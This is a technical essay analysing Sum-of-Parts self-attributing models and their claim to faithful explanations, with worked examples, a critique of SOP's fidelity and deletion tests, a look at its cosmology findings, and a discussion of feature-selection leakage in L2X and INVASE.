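Sum-of-Parts (SOP) converts a network that is already trained, called the backbone, and leaves its parameters unchanged. The converted model predicts

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, h(g_i \odot x).$$

Here $h$ is the backbone, $g_i$ is a mask of ones and zeros that defines group $i$, $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its mask value, and $c_i$ is the group's aggregation weight. You et al. published this design at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. It differs in several ways from the version they posted in October 2023.

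A component called the group generator creates the masks from the whole input. For a photograph, it first uses a copy of most of the backbone to turn each of the 196 patches into a vector that also reflects the rest of the picture. An attention layer then gives each patch a list of attention weights over all the patches. Each list can define a group by setting the mask to 1 for the 39 patches (20%) with the highest weights and to 0 for the rest. SOP keeps at most 20 of these groups, using lists from evenly spaced patches, and the groups may overlap.

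Lists from the same attention head tend to produce similar groups, so the model for cosmological maps uses four heads. The models for photographs and text use one. For photographs and text, SOP blurs the attention weights so that the selected features tend to be next to one another.

The backbone then makes a separate prediction from each masked input, so a single photograph takes up to 20 runs. Four fifths of the features in each input are zero, and the backbone gets no further training on such inputs. You et al. acknowledge that these inputs could be out-of-distribution, but argue that vision transformers perform well with missing patches and that zeros are less unusual in a map of matter density than in a photograph.

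The masks are binary because a fractional value would let part of a feature through. If a patch had a mask value of 0.01, the backbone would receive a faint copy of it and might still use it, even though the explanation would show the patch as nearly absent. The 2023 version of *Sum-of-Parts Models* (You, Qu and colleagues) used fractional masks, and about 60% of the features in a photograph had a non-zero value in each group. With binary masks, the backbone receives no part of a removed patch, but the choice of which patches to keep can still carry information about the answer.

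### A scaling factor for training

Binary masks make the generator difficult to train. Training follows the gradient of the loss, the quantity it tries to minimise, but a slight change in attention usually leaves the same patches in the top 20%, so the gradient through the mask is zero. SOP gets around this with a scaling factor for each group. If $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight of feature $j$ in list $i$, the factor is

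$$\lambda_i = \sum_{j \in G_i} a_{ij} - \sum_{j \notin G_i} a_{ij}.$$

For example, if the selected patches have 80% of the attention, $\lambda_i$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. In classification, the loss uses each group's prediction multiplied by $\lambda_i$. When a group's prediction helps, training can lower the loss by moving attention to the group's patches. When the prediction hurts, training moves attention to other patches, and some of them may eventually enter the group.

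The paper gives the final prediction both with and without the factor $\lambda_i$. An appendix passage about training gives the prediction as $\sum_i \lambda_i c_i y_i$, where $y_i$ is the backbone's prediction for group $i$. The main definition, the algorithm and the test of whether the contributions add up to the output all use $\sum_i c_i y_i$, and the main text describes the factor as part of the loss. The finished model therefore most likely predicts without $\lambda_i$, but this is worth checking in the released code before relying on the contributions.

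The two formulas can give very different contributions. If attention is spread evenly, the selected patches have only 20% of it, and the factor is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. Using the factor for predictions would then reverse the sign of the group's contribution. Leaving it out means training optimises a different sum from the one the model later uses to predict.

For regression tasks such as the one in the cosmology study, the factor multiplies each group's error instead of its prediction. The printed formula multiplies each scaled error by the group's weight, adds the results, and squares the total. Training could therefore also lower the loss by moving the factors towards zero, without improving any group's prediction.

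### Weights that can be exactly zero

The last component, the group selector, compares the backbone's hidden vector for each group with a query vector for the class in question. This gives each group a raw score $u_i$. Ordinary attention would convert the raw scores with the softmax formula, which gives every group a positive weight. SOP uses sparsemax, which subtracts the same threshold $t$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

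$$c_i = \max(0,\, u_i - t), \qquad \text{with } t \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i c_i = 1.$$

In the following example with four groups, the threshold is 0.3.

| Group | Raw score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight | Backbone's prediction | Contribution in SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

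The output is 4.5, and a user has to look at only two groups. Group 1 has more than twice the weight of group 2 but a smaller contribution.

If one group's raw score is at least 1 higher than every other group's, sparsemax gives that group all the weight. How often this happens depends on a setting $\beta$ that multiplies the raw scores. Tripling $\beta$ in the example would raise group 1's lead from 0.4 to 1.2 and change the first two weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 1 and 0.

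Each class has its own query and therefore its own set of weights. SOP can start training with the query equal to the class's row in the backbone's last layer. The raw score is then proportional to the group's own prediction for that class, apart from a constant. This means the selector initially gives the most weight to the groups with the highest predictions for the class, but training can change that.

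Weights for different classes are easy to misread. Each class's weights add up to 1, so they can't explain why the model predicted one class over another. That depends on the weights multiplied by the backbone's predictions. A DebugML blog post makes this mistake with a photograph of a goldfish. Two groups containing most of the fish have weights of 0.185 and 0.1554 for "goldfish", and another group has a weight of 0.3398 for "hen". The post adds the first two and concludes that they contribute more to "goldfish" than the other group does to "hen", by 0.3404 to 0.3398.

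### A weighted average cannot accumulate evidence

SOP's weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average that lies between the lowest and highest group predictions. If two groups each give a class a score of 3, the output is 3, no matter how different their evidence is.

The theorem that motivated SOP says that the right groups can bring insertion and deletion error to zero. It allows the groups' contributions to add up, whereas SOP averages a frozen backbone's outputs using weights that add up to 1. For $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ with every feature at 1, the correct output is 2 and the right groups are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Under the theorem, each group can contribute 1, for a total of 2. In SOP, a backbone that computes the function perfectly also returns 1 for each group, because only one of the two products survives the masking, but any weighted average of 1 and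 1 is 1. SOP could output 2 only by using a group that contains all three features, or a backbone that had learned to return 2 for each pair.

Interactions between groups cause a similar problem. If a question about a document can be answered only by combining two passages, and the backbone gets no useful information from either one alone, some group must contain both. Learned groups can do this because, unlike BagNet's fixed patches, they can combine features that aren't adjacent. However, the blur that SOP applies to photographs and text makes groups of distant features less likely.

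### Accuracy of the converted models

You et al. tested SOP on ImageNet-S, CosmoGrid and MultiRC. CosmoGrid contains simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which a convolutional network estimates two physical parameters. In MultiRC, the language model BERT reads a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct.

The researchers also converted post-hoc methods into self-attributing models by scoring the features with a method such as SHAP, keeping the top 20%, and using only those features to make the backbone's prediction. Lower values are better throughout the table.

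| Model | ImageNet-S, error rate | CosmoGrid, mean squared error | MultiRC, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone with the whole input | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.318 |
| SOP | 0.267 ± 0.017 | 0.025 ± 0.002 | 0.366 ± 0.021 |
| Top 20% by SHAP | 0.306 ± 0.027 | 0.028 ± 0.002 | 0.455 ± 0.032 |
| Top 20% by LIME | 0.327 ± 0.014 | 0.049 ± 0.003 | 0.475 ± 0.031 |
| Top 20% by RISE | 0.732 ± 0.009 | 0.036 ± 0.003 | 0.366 ± 0.025 |

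SOP had the lowest error of any self-attributing model in the comparison on ImageNet-S and CosmoGrid, and tied with RISE on MultiRC. But converting the backbone to an SOP model nearly tripled its error on ImageNet-S and CosmoGrid, and added about five percentage points on MultiRC. The explanation therefore describes a noticeably worse model, which will often disagree with the original.

SOP's advantage over SHAP is small on CosmoGrid, where the margins overlap, and the comparison also favours SOP in two ways. SOP can combine up to 20 groups that together cover much more than 20% of the input, while each converted method has one group. Methods such as SHAP and LIME also got only 20 runs of the backbone, to match SOP's compute. That is very few for scoring 196 patches, and more runs might have improved their selections. Three methods that train a network to quickly estimate Shapley values did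 much worse on ImageNet-S, with error rates between 0.71 and 0.83.

Using more groups would probably not close the gap to the backbone, because the researchers found that 20 were enough for good performance. Five groups that each contain 20% of a photograph could cover all of it if they didn't overlap, although groups from one attention head are similar and probably overlap a good deal. The remaining gap may come from the weighted average, or from giving the backbone so little of the photograph at a time.

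The 2023 version appeared to lose much less accuracy. On ten classes of ImageNet, You and colleagues reported 88.8% for SOP, 91.6% for the backbone and 85.6% for FRESH. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of object, the figures were 93.0% for SOP, 95.5% for the backbone and 93.0% for FRESH. However, telling ten classes apart is much easier than telling hundreds apart, and each group contained about three times as many features as in the later version.

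### Overlap with labelled objects

People can use a group more easily if it corresponds to something they recognise. You and colleagues measured this by comparing each group $g$ with the region $o$ that annotators had marked as the object:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|g \cap o|}{|g \cup o|}.$$

This measure, intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. SOP averaged 0.630 on ImageNet-S, ahead of 0.511 for the best converted method and 0.464 for FRESH. Part of this lead may come from the blur, since a connected region is more likely to match an object than scattered patches. On MultiRC, where annotators marked the relevant text, SOP scored 0.176, about the same as LIME (0.177) and FRESH (0.176).

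The ranking also depends on the measure. An earlier draft used a score called purity for the same photographs, and RISE came first with 0.441, followed by SOP with 0.394. In the main comparison, however, RISE had the lowest intersection over union of all the methods.

Overlap with objects measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The researchers also used the labelled objects for debugging, and found that with every method, the object made up a larger proportion of the groups in photographs the models classified correctly than in those they misclassified. They take this as a sign that errors come from relying on the background. Object size could produce the same pattern, because a larger object is easier to recognise and also fills more of any group.

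In another test, crowdworkers saw a photograph with SOP's groups for four possible classes and guessed which class the model had predicted. Other workers did the same with other methods' explanations. Each method's test used 100 photographs, with three workers per photograph. Most methods did about equally well, and the error bars were wide.

### Reading cosmology from the weights

One use of SOP is in cosmology. Matter bends the light of distant galaxies and slightly distorts their apparent shapes. By measuring about 100 million galaxies, cosmologists can reconstruct a map of where the matter is, called a weak lensing map. They want to use such maps to infer the matter density $\Omega_m$ and the fluctuation parameter $\sigma_8$, which describes how unevenly matter is distributed. Convolutional networks can estimate both from simulated maps, but it is unclear which structures in the maps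 they rely on.

You et al. converted one of these networks with SOP and examined voids, which are large regions with less matter than average, and clusters, which are small, very dense spots. The table shows the average weights of groups containing each structure, as reported in the 2025 paper and the 2023 version.

| Structure and parameter | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Voids, matter density | 55.4% | 50.7% |
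| Voids, fluctuation parameter | 54.0% | 41.5% |
| Clusters, matter density | 8.8% | 34.0% |
| Clusters, fluctuation parameter | 14.8% | 28.5% |

The result for clusters reversed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, You and colleagues reported as a new finding that clusters weigh more for the fluctuation parameter than for the matter density. The DebugML post repeats this, but also says that clusters have more weights below 0.1 for the fluctuation parameter, which seems to suggest the opposite. The 2025 paper reports that both structures weigh more for the matter density, and doesn't explain the change.

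The earlier result seemed to confirm that the model had learned real physics, because very dense clusters are rare and cosmologists expect their number to be especially sensitive to how unevenly matter is distributed. The reversal of that result shows that agreement with expert knowledge is weak evidence that a pattern in the weights will hold up.

Several changes in the method could have caused the reversal. The 2023 model divided each map into irregular segments and used fractional masks, while the 2025 model uses a regular grid and binary masks. The definition of a cluster also changed. In 2023, a group was a cluster if its average density was at least three standard deviations above the mean. An appendix to the 2025 paper counts bright pixels instead, and a group qualifies as a cluster once over 1.5% of them exceed that level. A group has about 870 pixels, so 14 bright ones are enough,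 and the same group can also be a void if most of its other pixels are dark. The appendix gives this threshold for a measure of group quality, but the reported weights are presumably based on the same labels.

Such definitions can affect the weights even within one model. In the 2023 study, raising the density threshold for clusters increased their average weight, especially for the fluctuation parameter.

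The form of the model may also leave the weights poorly determined, as can happen with attention weights. If a void group and a cluster group from the same map both give an estimate of 0.30 for the matter density, any split of the weight between them also gives 0.30. Two models could therefore make identical predictions while one gives most of the weight to voids and the other to clusters. The weights would correctly describe the sum in each model, but they would not show which structure contains more information about the universe.

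Average weights are also hard to compare between the two parameters. The averages cover only groups that the model used, and the weights for each parameter add up to 1, so a map with two active groups averages 50% per group and a map with three averages 33%. If the model tends to use more groups for the fluctuation parameter, the averages for both voids and clusters will be lower, even if their combined share is the same. This could produce the 2025 pattern even if both parameters depend equally on these structures.

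In both versions, voids have larger weights than clusters, and many voids have a weight of 100%. The 100% weights depend partly on sparsemax and its setting $\beta$, which determine how large a lead a group needs to get all the weight. An earlier study using gradient-based maps gives some support to the finding that voids matter more, because it also found that voids were the most important structure when the maps had little noise. But voids cover much more of the sky than clusters, and You and colleagues ask whether the voids' larger weights should be surprising. Comparing void groups with random groups of the same size would help to answer this.

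The converted model's accuracy is also a limitation. In 2023, the researchers found that SOP matched the original network's error only with the irregular segments. The 2025 model, which uses the grid, has nearly three times that error, so its weights may reflect what is easiest to predict from a fifth of a map instead of what the original network uses. Because the maps are simulated, researchers could test the cosmological claims directly by removing clusters or filling voids and measuring how the original network's estimates change. They could also train SOP several times with different random seeds to see whether the ranking of the weights stays the same.

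## The argument that built-in weights give a stronger guarantee

The designers of Sum-of-Parts (SOP) and similar networks call their explanations faithful by construction. Their argument has four steps:

1. The prediction equals a sum of terms, and each term is an aggregation weight times a group's prediction.
2. The model computes each group's prediction from the features in that group alone.
3. Each term is therefore the group's contribution, and the weight shows how much the model relied on the group.
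4. Post-hoc scores have no such identity behind them, so they may misdescribe the model.

The strongest form of the claim is in the 2023 version of SOP, where You and colleagues take the weights alone as the explanation and call it faithful because the prediction uses exactly these groups with exactly these weights. Their 2025 paper defines a contribution as the weight times the group's prediction, but they still write that voids "contribute 50.7%" to the estimate of matter density, although 50.7% is an average weight. In *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make much the same argument for HGNAN, an additive network for data in which one link can join many items, such as all the molecules in a chemical reaction.

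The argument's arithmetic is correct, but its weak point is treating a group's term in a sum as a measure of how much the model relied on that group.

### Other scores add up too

Shapley values and integrated gradients are complete, so they also satisfy an exact identity. Step 4 is therefore wrong as stated, and adding up exactly doesn't distinguish built-in contributions from these methods' scores.

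Unlike a Shapley value, each term in SOP's sum is a number the model computes on its way to the answer. SOP's code multiplies each group's prediction by a weight and adds up the products. An engineer can set one product to zero, leave the rest alone, and watch the output fall by exactly that product's original value. No similar test is possible with a Shapley value. In the OR model, each input has a Shapley value of ½, but a network that computes OR need not contain the number ½ anywhere.

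Built-in weights have the advantage of making the contribution a fact about the model's internal computation, which tests based only on outputs cannot establish. They also avoid the estimation error of SHAP and integrated gradients.

However, this guarantee is easy to obtain. Any network counts as self-attributing if all the features form a single group with a weight of 1. The group's contribution then equals the prediction, and the explanation is just that the input caused the output. The guarantee is informative only when the groups are small enough for the explanation to rule out some features as causes.

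Additive networks with different terms can also produce the same output. Suppose one network computes $h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2)$ and another computes $(h_1(x_1) + 5) + (h_2(x_2) - 5)$. Their outputs are the same for every input, but each feature's contribution differs by 5 between the two networks. Each set of contributions accurately describes its own network, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how the output depends on $x_1$.

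### What happens inside a group

Step 2 holds for SOP as long as the masks stay the same, because changing a patch outside a group then cannot change that group's prediction. But the masks depend on the whole input, so changing that patch can change the masks and, through them, the group's prediction.

Within a group, the backbone is as opaque as before. A group in a photograph has 39 patches, and the backbone combines them in whatever way it learned. If a group contains both a husky's head and the snow behind it, the group's contribution doesn't show which of the two produced the prediction. Finding out would require a gradient or a SHAP score within the group, which would bring back all the doubts about those scores.

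Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, show what happens when a method does divide a group's result among its members. They explain classifiers that take a majority vote over many random subsets of an input's words. This is a defence against attacks, since an attacker who changes a few words affects only some of the votes. Each subset $z$ has $k$ words, and each word in it gets an equal share of the vote:

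$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\Pr\big(i \in z \text{ and } z \text{ votes for the predicted label}\big).$$

Wang and Jia call these scores intrinsically faithful. The scores add up to the label's share of the vote, and they take almost no extra computation because the classifier has already counted the votes. The groups are random, so unlike SOP's, they don't depend on the input's content.

If a text has three words, each subset contains two of them, and a subset votes "harmful" only when it contains word 1, then two of the three possible subsets vote "harmful". The vote share is ⅔.

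| Word | Score | Vote share without this word | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ |
| 2 | ⅙ | 1 | −⅓ |
| 3 | ⅙ | 1 | −⅓ |

Words 2 and 3 together get half of the credit, although neither has ever caused a "harmful" vote. Removing either one raises the vote share, because every remaining subset then contains word 1. The ranking is still right. Wang and Jia prove that their scores order features as Shapley values would. They deliberately drop the rule that a feature with no effect must score zero, because users often care only about the order. But a user then can't infer from the size of a word's score, or even its sign, what would happen without that word.

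Another worry about step 2 is that masked inputs are out-of-distribution. You et al. reply that vision transformers cope well with missing patches because their pretraining includes many artificially altered images. They also cite experiments in which a vision transformer mostly kept its original prediction when parts of a picture were blacked out, while ResNet, a convolutional network, suffered more. This is reasonable support for the photograph model, although SOP blacks out four fifths of every picture. It is weaker support for the text model, BERT, because the experiments used images.

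A better reply is that the masked pictures are the inputs the converted model really uses. Strange behaviour on masked pictures can distort SHAP's explanation of a prediction made from the whole picture, whereas in SOP it makes the prediction itself worse and the contribution still records it correctly. The remaining danger is that a person misreads the group. For example, they might assume that the backbone recognised the object in the group when it actually responded to the outline of the blacked-out area.

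### From a contribution to reliance

Step 3 claims that the term is the group's contribution and that the weight measures reliance. The first claim is true by definition, but the second fails in very small examples.

This example uses two models, each with two groups of features. To measure the effect of removing one group, we leave it out and rescale the other group's weight to 1, as happens when a model computes its weights with softmax.

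| | Weight | Group's prediction | Contribution | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, group A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | −4.41 |
| First model, group B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Second model, group A | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second model, group B | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the first model, as in the earlier examples, the group with the larger weight contributes less. Removing it raises the output from 0.59 to 5. In the second model, each group contributes half of the output, but removing either one leaves the output at 4 because the other group's weight rises from 0.5 to 1.

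The general rule follows from the renormalisation. If group $i$ has weight $c_i$ and prediction $y_i$, and the output is $f$, then removing the group leaves $(f - c_i y_i)/(1 - c_i)$. The removal effect is therefore

$$r_i = \frac{c_i}{1 - c_i}\,(y_i - f).$$

A group's effect depends on whether its prediction lies above or below the weighted average. A group whose prediction equals the average has no effect, however large its contribution.

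SOP uses sparsemax instead of softmax, so it can give a group a weight of exactly zero. In the earlier example of SOP's selector, four groups had weights of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 and predictions of 3, 8, 6 and 1. Removing group 1 changes the weights of groups 2 and 3 to 0.75 and 0.25 and raises the output from 4.5 to 7.5. Group 3 now contributes to the output, although its original weight was zero. A zero weight means that a group adds nothing to the current sum, but the model may still use that group if the input changes slightly.

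For the cosmology model, reading weights as shares of the prediction is less misleading than for a classifier, because every group estimates the same positive quantity. Suppose a void group with a weight of 0.6 estimates the matter density at 0.30, and a cluster group with a weight of 0.4 estimates it at 0.28. The void group's share of the output is 62%, close to its weight. But removing the void group only lowers the estimate from 0.292 to 0.28, about 4%. A cosmologist who reads "voids contribute 60%" could easily expect a much larger change.

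#### Overlapping groups

So far, removing a group has meant dropping it from the average. Another way is to blank out its features in the input, and the difference matters when groups overlap. For example, the two groups in the second model, which has two weights of 0.5 and two predictions of 4, could both contain the one feature that their predictions depend on.

| What happens to group A | Output afterwards | Change |
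|---|---|---|
| Its term becomes zero and group B's weight stays at 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| It drops out and group B's weight rises to 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Its features become blank, so both predictions fall to 0 | 0 | 4 |

The contribution is 2 in every row. It gives the exact answer for the operation in the top row, which edits the model's internal arithmetic. People who ask whether a model relied on part of a photograph usually mean the operation in the bottom row. In a real SOP model, blanking out the features would also make the generator choose new groups, so the result could differ from all three rows.

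#### What the weight does measure

The weight has an exact meaning of its own. It is the rate at which the output rises with the group's prediction if all the weights stay the same. In SOP they usually don't, because the hidden vector that produces a group's prediction also helps to determine its weight. When the input changes slightly, the output changes by

$$df = \sum_i c_i\, dy_i + \sum_i (y_i - f)\, dc_i.$$

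The weights describe only the first sum. The second sum is the effect of shifting weight towards groups with high or low predictions, and it can be larger than the first. The older self-explaining networks had a training penalty to keep it small, but the published training loss for SOP has no such penalty.

Feng and colleagues deal with this differently. After training HGNAN, they store the attention weight it gives each neighbouring item and reuse those weights for every prediction. Deleting one neighbour's term then changes the score by exactly that term and leaves the other weights unchanged. This makes contributions more useful, but the model's attention can't respond to new values.

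The HGNAN paper also says that a larger attention weight means the neighbour contributes more strongly, but this holds only if the neighbours' feature responses are of similar size. The feature weights are even less meaningful, because HGNAN learns both a weight and a function for each feature. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 can become 0.8 and 0.2 without changing any prediction if the first function is multiplied by 0.625 and the second by 2.5. Each feature's contribution, which is the product of its weight and its function, stays the same. SOP's weights are better defined in this respect, because the frozen backbone fixes the scale of the group predictions.

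### Contributions to a class score have no natural zero

For a classifier, even the contributions depend on an arbitrary choice. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits to probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

Adding the same constant to all of the backbone's logits does change the contributions. In the selector example, the two active groups contributed 2.1 and 2.4. If the logits were all 10 higher, they would contribute 9.1 and 5.4. The weights would stay the same, because SOP computes them from hidden vectors, not logits. The group that contributed less would now contribute more, although the model would predict every class with the same probability as before.

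Comparing two classes doesn't solve the problem, because SOP uses different weights for each class. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for "goldfish" and 0.3 and 0.7 for "hen". Their logits are 6 and 2 for "goldfish" and 1 and 4 for "hen".

| Contribution to "goldfish" minus contribution to "hen" | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the original logits | 3.9 | −2.2 | 1.7 |
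| With every logit lowered by 10 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The total stays the same because each class's weights add up to 1, but it is divided differently between the groups. With the original logits, group 1 seems to be the reason for choosing "goldfish". After the change, group 1 seems to count slightly against "goldfish".

Using the same weights for every class would fix this, since the added constant would then cancel within each group. Another solution is to subtract the backbone's logits for a blank image. That amounts to choosing a baseline, so built-in contributions still require the same choice as SHAP and integrated gradients.

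### The fidelity test

You and colleagues support the argument with a test called fidelity. It adds up an explanation's scores for each class, converts the totals $\sum_i \alpha_i$ to probabilities, and compares them with the model's own:

$$\text{fidelity} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x)\big)\ \Big\|\ \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\Big)\Big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge, so lower is better. On ImageNet, all self-attributing networks score 0, while SHAP scores 0.015, RISE 0.884, LIME 3.866, integrated gradients 7.161 and Grad-CAM 10.406. You et al. conclude that the post-hoc methods are not faithful to the model's prediction.

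The zeros follow from how the models are built and are not experimental results. A self-attributing network's output is the sum of its contributions, so the test compares a number with itself. The models that You and colleagues built from post-hoc scores also get a perfect score of 0, because each one passes a single group to the backbone and that group's contribution is the whole prediction. A model that chose its 20% of patches at random would also score 0.

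The test is also unfair to complete scores such as SHAP and integrated gradients, because it leaves out the baseline prediction. Suppose a model gives two classes logits of 2 and 0, and logits of 1 and −1 for the baseline. Perfectly complete scores add up to the difference, which is 1 for each class. The model's probabilities are 88% and 12%, but the summed scores give 50% and 50%, so fidelity is 0.33. Adding the baseline logits back would bring it to 0. This omission and a coarse approximation of the integral may each explain part of the poor result for integrated gradients. SHAP's 0.015 is too close to zero to be much evidence of unfaithfulness.

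Grad-CAM's heat map was not designed to add up to a logit. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) points out that many attribution methods don't specify how to reconstruct the model's output from their scores. A fidelity of 10.4 confirms that summing the heat map is the wrong way to reconstruct the output, but it gives little evidence about whether the map highlights the right region.

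The comparison also checks SOP's contributions against the converted model but SHAP's scores against the original backbone. LIME's weights would score 0 too if checked against the linear model that LIME fits. A consistent test would measure how closely SOP's summed contributions match the backbone's output, and the result would not be 0.

The values for the other two datasets need checking before anyone relies on them. Six of the ten post-hoc methods have identical entries for CosmoGrid and MultiRC, down to the third decimal of the error margin. This is probably a copying error, because CosmoGrid consists of maps and MultiRC of text.

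### Insertion and deletion tests

SOP could in principle score badly on insertion and deletion tests, so these tests are more informative than fidelity. The table shows the results for SOP, FRESH and three of the models converted from post-hoc scores.

| Model | ImageNet, insertion (high is good) | ImageNet, deletion (low is good) | MultiRC, insertion (high is good) | MultiRC, deletion (low is good) |
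|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOP | 0.930 | 0.109 | 1.018 | 0.949 |
| Top 20% by SHAP | 0.878 | 0.421 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| Top 20% by LIME | 0.859 | 0.476 | 0.869 | 0.778 |
| Top 20% by RISE | 0.635 | 0.708 | 0.961 | 0.832 |
| FRESH | 0.759 | 0.417 | 0.937 | 0.710 |

Of the models compared, SOP did best on both ImageNet tests and on the MultiRC insertion test, but worst on the MultiRC deletion test.

You et al. explain the poor deletion result by saying that groups compensate for one another. In their example, a photograph shows several flowers. Removing the flower in the upper left corner destroys the prediction of a model that uses only that flower, but makes little difference to a model that averages over all of them. The deletion test favours the first model, although the second model's explanation may be just as faithful. They add that the second model could give the flower a small score that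 correctly reflects the small drop.

The explanation is plausible and fits another of their experiments. On ImageNet-S, the error rate stopped improving after five groups, so most of the 20 groups are probably redundant. But then redundancy should also have hurt the deletion score on ImageNet, where SOP did best.

It also undermines step 3. If other groups compensate for a missing group, that group's contribution overstates how much the output would drop without it. The flower's small score matches the drop only if the other weights stay fixed. In the model with two weights of 0.5 and two predictions of 4, each group has a score of 2, but removing one doesn't change the output.

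#### What the adapted tests measure

The usual tests add or remove single features in order of their scores, which doesn't suit overlapping groups. You et al. therefore enlarge or shrink all of a model's groups at once, in steps of 10% of the input. They divide the highest class probability by its value on the whole input, so an insertion score can exceed 1.

For SOP and FRESH, the attention weights that form the groups determine the order in which features enter a group. The aggregation weights and the contributions don't affect this order. A good result therefore shows that SOP can predict well from small groups, but it doesn't test whether a group's score is right.

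The models also differ in ways that affect the results. SOP can use up to 20 groups and a converted model only one, as in the comparison of error rates. In the deletion test, You and colleagues give a wrong prediction the worst possible score of 1, which favors accurate models. SOP had the lowest error rate on ImageNet-S, while RISE had the highest among the models that used the same backbone and also had the worst deletion score. If the penalty applies at every stage of deletion, it also works against the purpose of the test, because a model should start making mistakes when its most important features are removed.

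Some of the ImageNet results depend on the neutral value. When the researchers replaced missing patches with a random colour from the picture instead of zeros, SOP scored 0.910 on insertion and SHAP scored 0.909, a difference well within the error margins. SOP kept a clear lead on deletion, scoring 0.106 against 0.228 for BagNet, the next best. On CosmoGrid, each of the ten converted models has the same score for insertion and deletion. Either the two tests ran the models on the same inputs or someone copied a column, so these results can't support a conclusion about deletion.

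The 2023 version contains a test that does depend on the aggregation weights. You et al. gave each pixel the sum of the weights of its groups, then inserted or deleted pixels in that order. On ImageNet, SOP narrowly beat SHAP on insertion, by 0.615 to 0.613. On deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.393, behind integrated gradients (0.236), SHAP (0.301) and LIME (0.380). When they deleted whole groups instead, SOP came first with 0.284, against SHAP's 0.301. They comment that SOP does not promise comprehensive attributions, meaning that the model may not need the features SOP highlights. That describes the method fairly, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that a group's weight shows how much the model relied on it.

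A direct test would remove one group at a time, rerun the whole model and compare the change in output with the group's contribution. The theory behind SOP defines insertion and deletion error in nearly this way, but the experiments don't report either error for the trained models.

### Which model the guarantee covers

SOP's contributions describe the converted model, but they are not guaranteed to describe the backbone, which processes the whole input at once and can combine features that never appear in the same group.

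On ImageNet-S, SOP has an error rate of 26.7% and the backbone has one of 9.7%, so SOP is wrong and the backbone is right on at least 17% of the photographs. On those, SOP's contributions explain an answer that the backbone didn't give. The two models may also reach the same answer for different reasons.

The guarantee depends on which model people use. If a hospital diagnoses patients with the converted model, the contributions are exact terms of the calculation behind each diagnosis. If the hospital keeps using the original network and runs SOP alongside it to explain the results, SOP becomes a post-hoc method with the same role as the linear model in LIME, and it needs the same tests against the network it is supposed to explain.

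The guarantee also covers only a single trained model. Caraker and colleagues prove that if two correlated features play symmetrical roles, any complete ranking that is faithful to each model will rank each feature above the other in half of the retrained models. This also applies when the scores are built into the model.

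## Information carried by the choice of features

In a network like Sum-of-Parts (SOP), a feature that belongs to no group can still determine the answer. The component that forms the groups receives the whole input, so its choice of features can depend on the answer and reveal it. Leakage is information about the answer carried by the choice of features instead of by their values.

A model with three features shows this. The first two are always 1, and the third is the class, 0 or 1. A selector keeps $x_1$ if the class is 1 and $x_2$ if it is 0, and sets the other two features to zero. A predictor receives the result and outputs its first entry.

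| Input | Selected feature | What the predictor receives | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | $x_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | $x_2$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

The output is always correct, although the predictor never receives $x_3$. If we write the model as a weighted sum with one group and a weight of 1, the contribution equals the output. But the explanation for the first row attributes the output to $x_1$, which is the same in every input, and none of it to $x_3$, the only feature that changes the output.

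### Classifying digits from one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, identified this problem in methods that train a selector and a predictor together. The purpose of such methods is speed. LIME and SHAP run a model many times for each explanation, whereas a trained selector picks the important features in a single pass. Two well-known examples, L2X and INVASE, look for a selector and a predictor $q$ that maximise

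$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid \text{selected features}) - \lambda\,|S|\big],$$

where $y$ is the label, $|S|$ is the number of selected features and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. (L2X fixes the number in advance instead of using a penalty.)

This objective does not require the information about $y$ to come from the features' values. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution with a penalty selects at most one feature per input. The selector itself classifies the input and selects a different feature position for each class, and the predictor learns which class each position represents.

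They observed this with handwritten digits, where L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while passing on a single pixel out of 784. To measure how much the selected pixels' values reveal, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels removed. The choice of removed pixels doesn't depend on the digit, so the evaluator can't learn a code from it.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
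|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-x | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. The last row shows REAL-x, Jethani and colleagues' remedy, which trains its predictor the same way as EVAL-X. The selector then learns to choose features for that predictor, which never adapts to the selector's choices.

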